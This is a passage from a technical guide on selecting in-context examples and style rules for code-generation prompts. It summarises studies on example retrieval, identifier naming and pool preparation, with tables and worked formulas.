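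None of the models they tested was a reasoning model, one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Cheng and colleagues used solutions from such a model, DeepSeek-R1, as examples for other models. These worked better than ordinary worked solutions but rarely better than no examples. GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model, and its Java scores fell sharply when Cheng and Mastropaolo added examples under a short system prompt. Reasoning evidently doesn't always protect a model from the effects of a bad example. But this result comes from one mid-sized open model, so it is weak evidence about the far stronger reasoning models available at the end of 2026.

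### The price of a style rule

Written rules can also make code less correct. Wang and colleagues tested four versions of a request for readable, simple and robust code on DeepSeekCoder-6.7B, an early code model, generating ten programs per prompt for each of 20 Python tasks. Without style guidance, 67.0 percent of the programs were correct, compared with 57.5 percent with a short guideline before the function and 68.5 percent with a more detailed one in the same place. When the guidelines were at the end of the function's docstring instead, only 37.5 percent were correct with the short version and 39.0 percent with the detailed one.

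The style of the correct programs improved somewhat. Human raters found all four sets more robust and three of them slightly more readable, but only one more concise. The guidelines had conflicting aims, since the detailed versions asked for comments and input checks as well as simplicity.

These numbers are out of date. They come from a model with no training in following instructions, so a guideline inside a docstring was just more text for it to continue. Wang and colleagues also chose tasks that the model could already solve with the plain prompt, which gave that prompt an advantage. Still, the loss has not disappeared entirely. Zhong and colleagues also measured one with later models, so each item in a long list of style rules needs a reason.

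### A decision procedure

The evidence favours starting with the least and adding to it.

1. Run a few typical requests with neither examples nor style rules. These will usually reveal the model's default style. If it is acceptable, stop there.

2. If the code is wrong because the request was vague, fix the request. Add the signature and one or two input-output tests, including an edge case. Solved requests are a roundabout way to specify behaviour, and in Java they did serious harm.

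3. If the missing feature fits in a sentence that a reviewer could check, write a rule. This is particularly true of things the code should leave out. Two examples without docstrings had no effect on Gemini's docstrings, while a rule removed most of them. Conditions also belong in rules. "Stop with an error if a required price is missing, and skip it if the price is optional" covers two cases, and a single example may show only one. A rule may also be necessary when a repository's existing code shows a different style from the one its owners now want.

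4. If the feature is a format that is hard to describe, use an example. Suppose a team records events like this:

```python
log("price.missing", item="jam", action="skip")
```

In words, that is an event name made of a noun, a dot and a state, followed by named fields, with the affected item first and the program's response last. The description is longer than the line of code and still doesn't specify whether to write "skip" or "skipped".

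5. Use both when a rule leaves room for interpretation or when an example contains something that could do harm if the model copied it. "Minimal" is a good candidate, since people disagree about how much code is too much. Bohr's shortest programs came from rules and examples together. For the log format, a combined prompt might look like this:

```
If a price is missing, log it, then raise an error.
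Use the log format shown below. Nothing else in the example is required.
```

def find_address(addresses, name):
    if name not in addresses:
        log("address.missing", item=name, action="stop")
        raise LookupError(name)
    return addresses[name]
```

The first line states the behaviour, so the model doesn't have to infer it from a function about addresses. The second separates the format from incidental features such as the early check and `LookupError`. None of these experiments tested such a disclaimer, and a model may well copy the check and the error type anyway, but trying it takes only one sentence.

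## Preparing the pool and checking each example

When a feature does need an example, most teams look for one in code they already have, and that code has plenty of incidental features of its own. Preparing a pool takes six steps:

1. State which programs and styles the prompt must serve. These are the target.
2. List the style choices that matter for them.
3. Label a sample of the pool by those choices.
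4. Compare the shares in the sample with those the target calls for.
5. Fill the gaps.
6. Remove duplicates, failing code and anything that contains the answer to a test request.

### The target and the list of choices

The target comes first because a correct example can still do harm. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave open models 32 labelled film reviews, some of which they had altered. One alteration changed "can" to "can't" in "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", and changed the label from positive to negative. Every label was still correct, but accuracy on ordinary reviews fell, in some cases below accuracy with no examples. Irrelevant numbers in worked mathematics problems also lowered accuracy.

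Qiu and colleagues define the utility of an example *e* in an example set *S* as the model's error rate without it minus the error rate with it:

$$\text{utility}(e)=\text{error}(S\setminus e)-\text{error}(S)$$

The error rate depends on the requests used to measure it, so the same example can have positive utility for one target and negative for another. None of their tasks involved code, but the definition also applies to code.

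A target can be short. Suppose three teams are starting a shared Python library for looking up prices, stock levels and addresses. Their target could be that functions must check that an entry exists before using it, but programmers may return the result however they like.

Wang and colleagues' 24 types of difference make a good checklist for the second step, though not all of them are worth labelling. Spacing and blank lines can be left out because a formatter, a program that tidies layout automatically, can fix them after the model has finished. Differences in which functions the code calls are more important. They were the most common difference between generated and human code, appearing in 54 to 73 percent of the generated programs in the study, depending on the model. In one task, the human solution called the project's own `match_file_by_prefix`, while the models used Python's built-in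 `startswith`. The list should stay short because the fourth step compares choices in pairs, and ten choices make 45 pairs.

### Labelling a sample

Software can apply many of the labels. In *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, Tamura and Tsugawa (2026) used a parser, which splits code into its grammatical parts, to extract the names of functions, parameters and variables from GitHub projects. They calculated nine features for each kind of name, such as average length and how often the names contained underscores or internal capitals. A parser can also find loops and error handling.

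Other labels depend on meaning, such as whether a name describes what a variable holds. *Checkstyle+* (2025) adds a language model to a Java style checker to handle such rules. A model's labels need checking, and *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) suggests comparing them with labels from people who follow the same written guide.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) compared automatic labels with 618 human ones using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Three language models scored 0.69 to 0.71, and keyword rules scored 0.38. Those labels described why code was changed, so agreement on style labels may be higher or lower. Wang and colleagues' three annotators, all experienced Python programmers, also disagreed with each other on an average of 37.6 percent of labels before discussing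 them. It makes sense for two people to label the first 50 functions separately, then rewrite any definition they interpreted differently.

The size of the sample determines how precise the shares are. If a random sample of *n* functions has a share *p* with some feature, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a share of one half, the 95% margin of error is 7 percentage points with 200 functions and 14 with 50. A sample of 200 is enough to find a badly unbalanced pool.

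Where the code comes from also affects its variety. Tamura and Tsugawa found less diverse naming in recently created projects than in older ones, with clear declines around 2023 and 2024 in several languages. In five of the six languages they studied, projects used more similar names if their owners were closer in a collaboration network. The study can't show what caused either pattern. Still, a pool taken from one group's recent projects may be much less varied than its size suggests.

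### An inventory of 200 functions

Suppose the three teams label 200 of their existing functions by whether each one catches an error or checks for it beforehand, and whether it returns once at the end or as soon as it has an answer. The figures are invented.

| Team | Catches, single return | Catches, early return | Checks, single return | Checks, early return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
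| Stock | 24 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| Reports | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| All | 124 | 0 | 0 | 76 |

Taken one at a time, both choices look reasonably varied, with a split of 62 to 38 percent. But if they were unrelated, about 47 functions would catch errors and return early (200 × 0.62 × 0.38), and another 47 would check first and have a single return. There are none of either. The pool contains only these two patterns:

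```python
def find_price(prices, item):
    try:
        price = prices[item]
    except KeyError:
        price = None
    return price

def find_price(prices, item):
    if item not in prices:
        return None
    return prices[item]
```

The shared library requires checks, which rules out the first pattern and leaves 76 functions. All 76 return early, although the target leaves that choice open. Adding more of them to the prompt would only strengthen the accidental pattern. The way to break the link is to add functions that check first and have a single return:

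```python
def find_price(prices, item):
    price = None
    if item in prices:
        price = prices[item]
    return price
```

Such functions may already exist outside the sample. If a random sample of 200 contains none, they probably make up less than 1.5 percent of the pool, since at that share a sample would miss them all only about 5 percent of the time. A pool of 5,000 functions could still contain up to 75 of them, so it is worth searching before writing new ones.

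If the search fails, the payments team's functions are good candidates for conversion, because they already have a single return and only their error handling needs to change. Converting 20 of them and adding 20 of the existing early-return functions would make a pool of 40. Each converted function should be run against the original's tests, because checking for a problem first and catching the error sometimes behave differently. For example, a program that checks whether a file exists before opening it can still fail if something deletes the file in between.

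Mixed examples may not be enough, since the counterexamples that Si and colleagues gave GPT-3 only partly overcame its preferences. Instructions and explanations sometimes worked better. For the instruction-trained version, counterexamples gained 21 percentage points, an instruction to use the feature it usually ignored gained 24, and an explanation after each example gained 34. The instruction did not help the original GPT-3. Still, a short sentence such as "Either return style is fine" seems worth adding to the mixed examples.

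### Copies, failing code and answers

Duplicates make the inventory misleading, since a function pasted into 30 files counts 30 times. Removing exact copies isn't enough. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (2026) finds that exact matching removes little of a file's version history, which consists largely of near-identical versions. A simple check for near-copies is to divide the number of distinct tokens that two functions share by the number that appear in either, then review the pairs with high scores.

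Repeated code also wastes space in the prompt. *Better Call Grep* (2026) tested ways of retrieving code from a repository to help a model complete a line or passage. Better ranking alone raised the rate of exact matches in Python from 38.61 to 39.12 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2, and removing repeated snippets contributed more.

The next check is to run the code. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?*, ran the reference solutions in two test collections and dropped every task whose solution failed its own tests. This left 362 of 381 tasks from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles, and 1,427 of 1,825 from DevEval, a collection of tasks from real Python repositories. The check removed more than a fifth of the DevEval tasks, so even code from a working project may not run on its own.

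Passing tests is also not enough, since about 18 percent of the passing programs that Wang and colleagues checked by hand were wrong. A person should therefore read every example that goes into a prompt and check it for security flaws, which ordinary tests seldom reveal.

Finally, the pool must not contain the answers to the requests that will test it. Finding an existing solution is helpful in everyday use, but in a test it can make a poor example set look good. Li and colleagues excluded each puzzle's own solution by its question number and each repository function by its file and line numbers, but this can miss copies stored elsewhere. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025), which looked for test answers in models' training data, notes that identical functions can appear in different repositories. The search for near-copies should therefore also include the test answers.

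It also helps to save the final pool with a note of how each example got into it. Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026) point out in *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization*, a review of 29 studies, that results are hard to reproduce because there is no standard way to choose examples.

### Names, layout and implementation

Li and colleagues then tested which parts of an example a model uses. They took examples that helped, changed one kind of feature at a time, and measured how many tasks the model still solved. The four models were GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, all from 2024 and far weaker than the models available at the end of 2026.

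Three of the eight alterations replaced the names of functions, variables or both with numbered ones such as `function0` and `var0`. Three more changed the layout by removing indentation, removing line breaks, or turning the code into a list of tokens. The other two changed the implementation by putting keywords and operators into English phrases or by swapping `for` and `while` loops. The table shows pass@1 in percent for Python tasks.

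| Change to the example | Qwen-7B, LeetCode | DeepSeek, LeetCode | Qwen-32B, LeetCode | Qwen-32B, DevEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.46 | 63.54 | 98.62 | 36.79 |
| Functions numbered | 82.87 | 55.52 | 96.69 | 31.18 |
| Variables numbered | 62.98 | 41.44 | 93.09 | 31.04 |
| Both numbered | 55.52 | 42.54 | 89.23 | 26.91 |
| No indentation | 83.98 | 64.09 | 94.48 | 35.25 |
| No line breaks | 81.49 | 73.20 | 93.92 | 33.36 |
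| List of tokens | 71.27 | 79.01 | 87.02 | 32.45 |
| English phrases | 72.93 | 66.02 | 92.27 | 32.24 |
| Loops swapped | 85.08 | 59.94 | 97.51 | 34.83 |
| No example given | 38.40 | 30.94 | 55.25 | 15.21 |

Removing meaningful names lowered Qwen-7B's LeetCode score by 31 points, while removing indentation lowered it by about 2.5. Most of the 31-point loss came from variable names. The larger Qwen model lost only 9 points without meaningful names. Layout had less consistent effects. DeepSeek did better when the example was a list of tokens than when it was normal code, but GPT-4o-mini lost 12 points from the same change in Java.

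The LeetCode figures are weak evidence about generalising from one task to another, because the altered example was a correct solution to the same task the model had to solve. They mainly show how well a model can read a disguised answer. The DevEval examples are closer to normal use because they were other code from the same repository. Replacing all the names in them with numbered ones lowered the four models' scores by 7 to 12 points, so names matter there too, though less than on LeetCode.

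Misleading names lowered scores even more. Li and colleagues replaced variable names with common ones from other programs, which look normal but describe the wrong thing. Scores were lower with these names than with numbered ones in 11 of 12 comparisons. On LeetCode in Python, Qwen-32B scored 85.64 percent with misleading names and 93.09 percent with numbered ones.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) found the same when models had to finish a partly written function. Compared with the original names, names taken from an unrelated program reduced pass@1 by 17 to 34 percent, while neutral placeholders reduced it by at most about 6 percent and slightly improved it for one model. Names mattered little when the answer was visible in the surrounding code, such as when a model had to identify a variable's type from the value assigned to it. The study changed names in the unfinished function rather than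 in an example, and its models are also old. But *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model, kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed scrambled code. An out-of-date name is therefore a good reason to correct or reject an example.

Making every name in an example as clear as possible can lower a model's score. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the variable names to be concise and meaningful. On LeetCode this made little difference to three of the models and helped DeepSeek. On DevEval it lowered Qwen-32B's score from 36.79 to 27.05 percent, below its score with numbered names, and the other three models showed the same pattern. DeepSeek did worse with these examples than with none.

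Li and colleagues point out that the new names were less similar to the originals on DevEval than on LeetCode. Another possible reason is that a model can recognise `var0` as a placeholder, whereas a plausible new name looks like one the repository uses. Either way, examples from a repository should keep their real names unless those names are wrong.

All these scores measure correctness. Li and colleagues did not record whether the models adopted the naming style of their examples, so the results don't show which style an example should use.

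### What retrieved examples contributed

Li and colleagues also tested unaltered examples, retrieving five for each task. These were solved puzzles for LeetCode and snippets from the repository for DevEval. One retrieval method, BM25, relies on shared words. Others use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The table shows Qwen-32B's pass@1 in percent on Python tasks and includes one embedding method, gist-large.

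| Examples in the prompt | LeetCode | DevEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.25 | 15.21 |
| Five at random | 53.59 | 16.75 |
| Five by shared words | 54.97 | 26.70 |
| Five by embeddings | 52.49 | 36.79 |
| The task's own solution | 98.62 | 78.77 |

On DevEval, the right repository code more than doubled the score, while random snippets barely changed it. On LeetCode, no retrieval method gave any model a significant improvement, even when the method chose puzzles that needed the same kind of algorithm. In Python, Qwen-7B did worse with every retrieval method than with no examples.

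The LeetCode outputs are also evidence that models do not always copy their examples. Li and colleagues compared the outputs with the retrieved solutions using CodeBLEU, which measures how similar two programs are in text and structure. Outputs written with these solutions as examples were no more similar to them than outputs written without examples. The test was only for an increase in similarity, and the p-value was at least 0.99 in every setting, which suggests that similarity, if anything, fell. However, CodeBLEU scores whole programs, so a model could copy a small habit, such as an early return, without changing the score much.

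The gains on DevEval seem to have come mostly from facts about the project. In one task, the function had to return text starting with `urn:xmpp:caps#`. Qwen-32B left out this prefix until the prompt included a test showing the expected output. That test was for the same function the model had to write. This happened often with the embedding methods, which retrieved 52 to 67 percent of the target functions' own unit tests, compared with about 2 percent for BM25. Each function's own lines had been excluded but its tests had not, so part of the benefit was a clearer specification.

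To check this explanation, Li and colleagues took the BM25 prompts for 586 tasks and added one of the target's tests and the names that its reference solution used. Qwen-32B's score rose from 22.18 to 28.67 percent, close to the 31.23 percent it reached with embeddings. Part of that rise came from information in the reference solution, which nobody has when writing new code. Namespaces, which identify the part of a project each function belongs to, are available in normal use, and adding them to the embedding prompts raised Qwen-32B's score on the full set from 36.79 to 39.66 percent. An example from a repository should therefore keep its import lines and file path.

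## Choosing similar examples or varied ones

Once the pool is ready, a person can pick one small set of examples to use in every prompt, or a program can retrieve a new set for each request. Most retrieval programs choose examples only for their similarity to the request, but some also choose examples that differ from each other. Both methods can help a model write correct code, but nearly all of these programs compare the code's purpose and not its style.

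### Finding similar examples

BM25, the standard way to count shared words, gives a candidate a score by adding up one term for each word *w* in the new request *q*:

$$\text{BM25}(q,e)=\sum_{w\in q}\text{IDF}(w)\,\frac{f(w,e)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,e)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|e|}{\text{average length}}\right)}$$

Here $f(w,e)$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in the text of candidate $e$, and $|e|$ is the length of that text. IDF is larger for rarer words, so "write a function" adds almost nothing to the score in a pool where every request starts that way. The constant $k_1$, often between 1.2 and 2, limits how much repeats of a word can raise the score, and $b$, often 0.75, sets the penalty for long texts. The program scores every candidate and takes the top few.

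Nearest-neighbour selection compares embeddings instead. It takes the candidates with the highest cosine similarity to the new request:

$$\text{sim}(q,e)=\frac{q\cdot e}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert}$$

Matching by meaning can pair "prices of the listed items" with "cost of each product", although the two phrases share few words. *TraceLLM* (2026), on linking software requirements to related documents, recommends it over matching by words. The results for code, given below, are less clear. *TSTR* (2023) adds a small model that adjusts the embeddings so that requests with similar code have similar embeddings.

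CEDAR was an early use of retrieval for code prompts. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025) says it chose pairs of requests and answers by embeddings or word frequency. *Improving Deep Assertion Generation via Fine-Tuning Retrieval-Augmented Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) says CEDAR gave six retrieved examples to Codex, an early OpenAI code model, to help it write the lines in a test that check a result.

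*What Makes Good In-context Demonstrations for Code Intelligence Tasks with LLMs?* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) compared several methods of choosing examples for Codex prompts. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the reference exactly, with four examples per prompt. The first two methods used the same examples for every request.

| Selection method | Fixing short Java bugs | Writing short Python snippets |
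|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.95 | 16.00 |
| One from each of four clusters | 10.37 | 17.03 |
| BM25 | 30.45 | 18.53 |
| Embeddings (SBERT) | 26.15 | 16.13 |
| Embeddings (UniXcoder) | 29.93 | 16.00 |

BM25 did at least as well as the embedding models, except on ChatGPT, where one embedding method beat it on the Python task by 14.32 to 13.47 percent. Using similar examples tripled the score for fixing bugs but added only 2.5 points when Codex wrote new code.

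Exact match gives no credit for a correct answer with a different variable name, so an example that leads the model to copy the reference author's habits can raise the score without making any more programs correct. This could explain some of the gain on bugs.

Gao and colleagues also varied the order and number of examples. Putting the most similar example last was best in 17 of 27 comparisons. With BM25's examples on the Python task, however, this order scored 17.60 percent, below the 18.53 percent average for random orders. Four examples reached 95 to 98 percent of the best score on each task. With 64, the bug-fixing score fell sharply, because Codex could accept only 8,001 tokens and the program had to cut off more than 80 percent of the examples. Current models can accept far more.

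### Learning which examples help

Similar wording doesn't guarantee a useful example. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model-Aware In-Context Learning for Code Generation*, describe a request for a function that checks whether a number is greater than every element of an array. BM25 retrieved a function that checks whether two lines are parallel, apparently because both requests contained "write a function to check whether". Their own method, LAIL, found examples that go through a list. It works in five steps:

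1. For each solved request in the pool, use BM25 to find 50 similar ones.
2. Put each of the 50 in front of the request, one at a time, and measure how probable the model then finds the known correct program.
3. Label the five examples with the highest scores as helpful and the five with the lowest as unhelpful.
4. Train a small embedding model to place each request close to a helpful example and far from 64 others. One of these comes from the unhelpful five, and the rest are random.
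5. For a new request, take its nearest neighbours under the trained model.

The score in step 2 is the average log probability of the correct program's tokens:

$$\text{score}(e)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{u=1}^{|y|}\log p(y_u\mid e,\,x,\,y_{<u})$$

Here, *x* is the request, *y* is its correct program, and *e* is the candidate example. The program's probability without an example is the same for all 50 candidates, so ranking them by this score also ranks them by how much they raise that probability. For the Python pool of 384 problems, step 2 requires 19,200 scorings. Training the retriever afterwards took about an hour on four graphics processors.

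The table shows pass@1 in percent for GPT-3.5, a model from 2022.

| Selection method | Java | Python | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 44.83 | 20.00 | 21.85 |
| Random | 47.87 | 43.00 | 50.02 |
| BM25 | 50.91 | 47.40 | 53.25 |
| Embeddings (GraphCodeBERT) | 50.30 | 49.20 | 52.64 |
| LAIL | 53.14 | 50.60 | 54.71 |

The paper gives LAIL's gains over random selection as 8 to 33 points, but its table shows that these are the gains over using no examples. LAIL gained 5 to 8 points over random selection and only 1.4 to 2.2 over the best simple method for each language. In Python, that smaller gain was 1.4 points, or seven problems out of 500. Even random examples more than doubled the Python score, but such a large gain is no longer typical because many models can now solve these problems without examples.

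A company that sells access to a model may not reveal the probabilities that step 2 needs. Li and colleagues therefore trained a retriever on one model's scores and used it to choose examples for another model. With a retriever trained on GPT-3.5's scores, ChatGPT reached 56.2 percent in Python, compared with 54.8 percent with the best untrained method. *Instructive Code Retriever* (2024) is a later selector that also learns from a model's feedback.

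LAIL could unintentionally favour examples that match in style. Its score depends on the exact text of one correct program, so an example by that program's author may score well because it uses the same kind of loop and the same naming. The retriever sees only requests, which limits the effect, but if each team in the pool works on its own topics, the retriever could still learn which topics go with which coding habits. Li and colleagues asked developers to rate maintainability from 0 to 2, and LAIL averaged 1.78 against 1.67 for the best alternative. That rating reflects how readable the programs were and doesn't show whether they had become more alike.

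### Making the examples differ

The simplest way to get variety is to divide the pool into as many clusters as the prompt will have examples and take one from each. When Gao and colleagues did this, the scores in the table above rose only slightly, but the choice of set mattered less. On a third task, writing comments for code, the best and worst of three random sets differed by about 2.5 points on a measure of textual similarity, compared with about 0.6 with clustering.

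Coverage starts from what the answer will need. Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022), in *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization*, use the request "Book a meeting with Jake's supervisor". A similarity search may fill the prompt with meetings and never show how to look up a supervisor. Their algorithm tries to include both:

1. Have a small model, trained on the pool, draft a program for the request.
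2. Break the draft's syntax tree (a diagram of which parts of the program contain which others) into connected pieces, and sort them from largest to smallest.
3. For the largest piece not yet covered, find the examples that contain it and add the one whose request is most similar to the new one.
4. Cross off every piece that this example contains. Remove any example whose program is the same apart from its names and numbers.
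5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the prompt is full, going back to the complete list of pieces if everything has been crossed off.

A simpler version covers the words of the request, so it doesn't need a draft.

Levy and colleagues tested these methods with Codex and 24 examples per prompt. Each request in the calendar test combined two skills, such as creating an event and finding the people who report to someone. The pool had many programs for each skill alone but only 0, 8 or 32 that combined them. In the geography test, Codex had to write programs longer than any in the pool. The scores are percentages of exact matches.

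| Selection method | Calendar, 0 combined | Calendar, 8 combined | Calendar, 32 combined | Geography, longer programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 30.7 |
| Similarity | 17.0 | 34.0 | 50.3 | 64.3 |
| Covering words | 35.3 | 51.0 | 69.7 | 73.7 |
| Covering structures | 0.3 | 53.3 | 73.5 | 72.7 |

When the pool contained no combined programs, the small model couldn't draft a useful program, and choosing examples to cover structures failed completely. Choosing them to cover words still scored twice as high as choosing them by similarity. When the drafts were usable, covering structures with four examples did about as well as similarity with 24. Coverage helped much less on ordinary geography questions like those in the pool, raising the score from 86.3 to 88.7 percent.

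These programs were in specialised languages that Codex had to learn partly from the prompt. The result applies best to a private query language or an unfamiliar library. Covering every construct in the examples matters less when the model can already write the language, as with Python.

### Two formulas for variety

Maximal marginal relevance doesn't need a list of structures. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) traces it to work by Carbonell and Goldstein in 1998. The program first takes the most similar example. It then keeps adding the candidate with the highest value of

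$$\lambda\,\text{sim}(e,q)-(1-\lambda)\max_{s\in S}\text{sim}(e,s)$$

where *S* is the set so far. The first term rewards similarity to the request, and the second penalises similarity to the closest example already in the set. With λ = 1, this is plain similarity search.

Suppose the new request is to return the prices of the listed items, leaving out any item without a price. The prompt has room for three examples from a pool of five, labelled A to E. The scores below are invented. A, B and C have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.60 to D, and E has a similarity of 0.30 to all the others.

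| Candidate's request | Similarity to new request | Score for second place (λ = 0.6) | Score for third place (λ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: prices of listed books, leaving out any without one | 0.92 | already in | already in |
| B: the same for tickets | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| C: the same for tools | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| D: total price of an order | 0.75 | 0.21 | already in |
| E: weekday of a date | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

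Similarity alone picks A, B and C, three near-copies. With λ = 0.6, marginal relevance picks A, then D (0.6 × 0.75 − 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.21), then B. The result depends heavily on λ. At 0.8 the method picks the three near-copies again, and at 0.5 it picks A, D and E, so the model gets a date function unrelated to prices.

A determinantal point process scores a whole set at once. *Beyond Similarity* traces its use for selection to Kulesza and Taskar in 2012. If $r_i$ is the relevance of example *i* and $s_{ij}$ is its similarity to example *j*, the probability of a set is

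$$P(S)\propto\det(L_S),\qquad L_{ij}=r_i\,r_j\,s_{ij}$$

For two examples, the determinant is $r_1^2r_2^2(1-s_{12}^2)$, which is zero if they are identical. If relevance is measured by similarity to the request, the pair A and B scores 0.07, while A and D scores 0.30. Among sets of three, the set A, D and E scores highest and is about 11 times as probable as A, B and C. The date function is included here too, because its difference from the rest outweighs its low relevance. Checking every set takes too long for a large pool, so a program can instead build a set one example at a time, each time adding the one that raises the determinant most.

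Levy and colleagues also tried this method, which scored 59.7 percent on the calendar test with 32 combined programs. That was better than similarity but well below coverage, so knowing what the answer needs helped more than variety in general.

### When requests differ from the pool

More recent comparisons also favour mixing similar and varied examples, though the advantage is smaller on some tasks. In *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, Xiao, Zhao and Huang (2025) tested four methods on open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the models' accuracy, in percent, at turning questions about US geography into database queries when given four examples.

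| Selection method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.50 | 13.89 | 12.14 |
| Nearest neighbours | 62.79 | 61.14 | 60.14 |
| Nearest neighbours within 100 varied examples | 33.79 | 36.29 | 34.89 |
| Similarity and variety, weighted equally | 71.14 | 70.43 | 71.46 |

The last method is a form of marginal relevance that uses the average similarity to the examples in the set instead of the highest similarity. It beat nearest neighbours by 8 to 11 points. Reducing the pool to 100 varied examples beforehand lowered scores by about 25 points or more, presumably because it discarded too many relevant ones. The mixture gained about 11 points on questions that fine-tuned models had got wrong without examples, and 5 on those they had got right. Xiao and colleagues report that its relative advantage grew when the examples and questions came from different parts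 of the dataset.

They tested a larger mismatch with mathematics, using competition problems as the requests and either other competition problems or much easier school problems as the examples. With competition examples, nearest neighbours averaged 48.7 percent over eight set-ups and the varied subset averaged 46.7. (The paper's own averages are higher because they divide the sum of eight results by six.) With school examples, the varied subset did better, but only by about a point, 48.2 to 47.3, and the equally weighted mixture didn't help at all.

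Xiao and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why variety can help even when similar examples already cover everything the request needs. They treat each example as a list of features and assume that the model gives each feature a weight, choosing the weights that fit the examples with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose every feature adds 1 to the correct answer, and a request has features *a* and *b*, so its answer is 2. One example has features *a* and *x*, and the other has *b* and *x*, so their answers are also 2. The model then gives *x* a weight of 4/3 and *a* and *b* weights of 2/3 each, so it predicts 4/3 for the request. If the second example has a different extra feature, *y*, instead of *x*, every weight is 1 and the model correctly predicts 2.

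In this toy version, the regression attributes the effects of the features that matter to the shared feature *x*. Something similar could happen with an incidental feature of code, although a language model writing a program is very different from linear regression.

Other recent support for variety comes mostly from tasks other than coding. *Exploring the Role of Diversity in Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (Kapuriya and Ganguly, 2025) reports that reordering retrieved examples by marginal relevance consistently improved results. *KITE* (2025) reports gains on classification tasks from a method that also rewards variety.

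Similarity may matter less than it seems. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) tested how well models turn legal texts into executable decision rules, using one random example per prompt. The example's similarity to the correct answer only weakly predicted output quality, with correlations of 0.12 and 0.20. When the prompt also specified the inputs and outputs, the correlations rose to 0.36 and 0.38, which is another reason to specify the behaviour before tuning the examples. The findings also fit the results of Li, Chen and colleagues, whose similar examples helped with repository code but not with LeetCode puzzles.

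### Variety in topic and variety in style

None of these comparisons measured coding style, and the methods can't control it directly. Suppose the code for A, B, D and E catches an error when something is missing, while the code for C checks first. If the prompt has room for two examples, similarity picks A and B. Marginal relevance with λ = 0.6 picks A and D, which have different topics but the same error handling. It leaves out C, the only example in another style, because C's request is similar to A's.

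Retrieval can also turn a varied pool into a uniform prompt. In the invented inventory of 200 functions, a request about prices would probably retrieve the payments team's functions, which all catch errors. The prompt might then contain no functions that check first, although 38 percent of those in the pool do.

Similar examples may also encourage copying. *In-Context Learning with Iterative Demonstration Selection* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a general-knowledge question about dusting for which similarity search chose four other questions about dust as examples. ChatGPT wrongly answered "most buildings", the answer to the last example. It answered correctly when given unrelated examples. This is one multiple-choice question, but a model could carry over a habit from a similar function in the same way, particularly if that function's code also fits the new task.

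A varied set of examples may include irrelevant ones, which take up space in the prompt and may distract the model. Variety can also make the model follow the team's chosen style less consistently, because an example that breaks a pattern weakens it whether or not the team intended the pattern.

Researchers in other fields have noticed that examples chosen for variety often differ in the wrong features. *Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning* (2026), on extracting relations between people, places and other entities from text, points out that sentence embeddings often capture irrelevant context, so it compares only the words that express the relation. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) criticises earlier methods for measuring variety only on the surface of embeddings.

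Better code search may make the problem worse. *PseudoBridge* (2025) aims to improve code search by generating versions of a program that differ along six dimensions of style but keep the same logic. For example, one version might use a loop and another a call to `map`. A search model that learns to treat these versions as equivalent helps find code but can't detect when five examples all share a style. The generated versions could be more useful here, because they could fill gaps in a pool of examples once someone has tested them.

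### Filtering for the model's own style

*SRACG* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, favours examples that resemble what the model would write anyway, because an example that takes a different approach can lead the model to write incorrect code. The paper illustrates this with a function to capitalise each word in a sentence. Without an example, the model wrote a correct one-line list expression. When given a retrieved example that did the same job with a loop, the model put its list expression inside the loop and capitalised every letter separately.

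SRACG first selects the requests that need an example. The model writes 100 programs and a set of tests for each request, and the system runs every program on every test. It groups the programs that pass the same tests, then scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass. A high score for the best group means that many programs pass many of the same tests. Only the third of requests whose best groups score lowest get an example.

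For these requests, the system retrieves five candidates by embeddings and compares each with the program that the model wrote most often without an example. Half of this preference score comes from the code's structure, including counts of 24 kinds of syntax element and the depth of nesting. The other half comes from the order of its statements:

$$\text{order score}=\frac{\text{length of longest common subsequence}}{\text{length of longer sequence}}$$

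In the capitalisation example, the model's program has two assignments and a return. The loop version has two assignments, a `for`, another assignment, an expression and a return. Three of its six statements match the model's in the same order, so its order score is 3/6 = 0.5. An example with the same order as the model's program would score 1. After the order scores are halved, that example would lead the loop version by 0.25 points. SRACG adds the preference score to the similarity score, so this lead is enough to overcome a fairly large difference in relevance. The selected example goes into the prompt with a step-by-step explanation of its logic.

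The table shows pass@1 in percent on a stricter version of HumanEval.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 59.82 | 82.80 |
| Most similar example for every request | 56.21 | 80.22 |
| SRACG without the preference filter | 63.50 | 83.11 |
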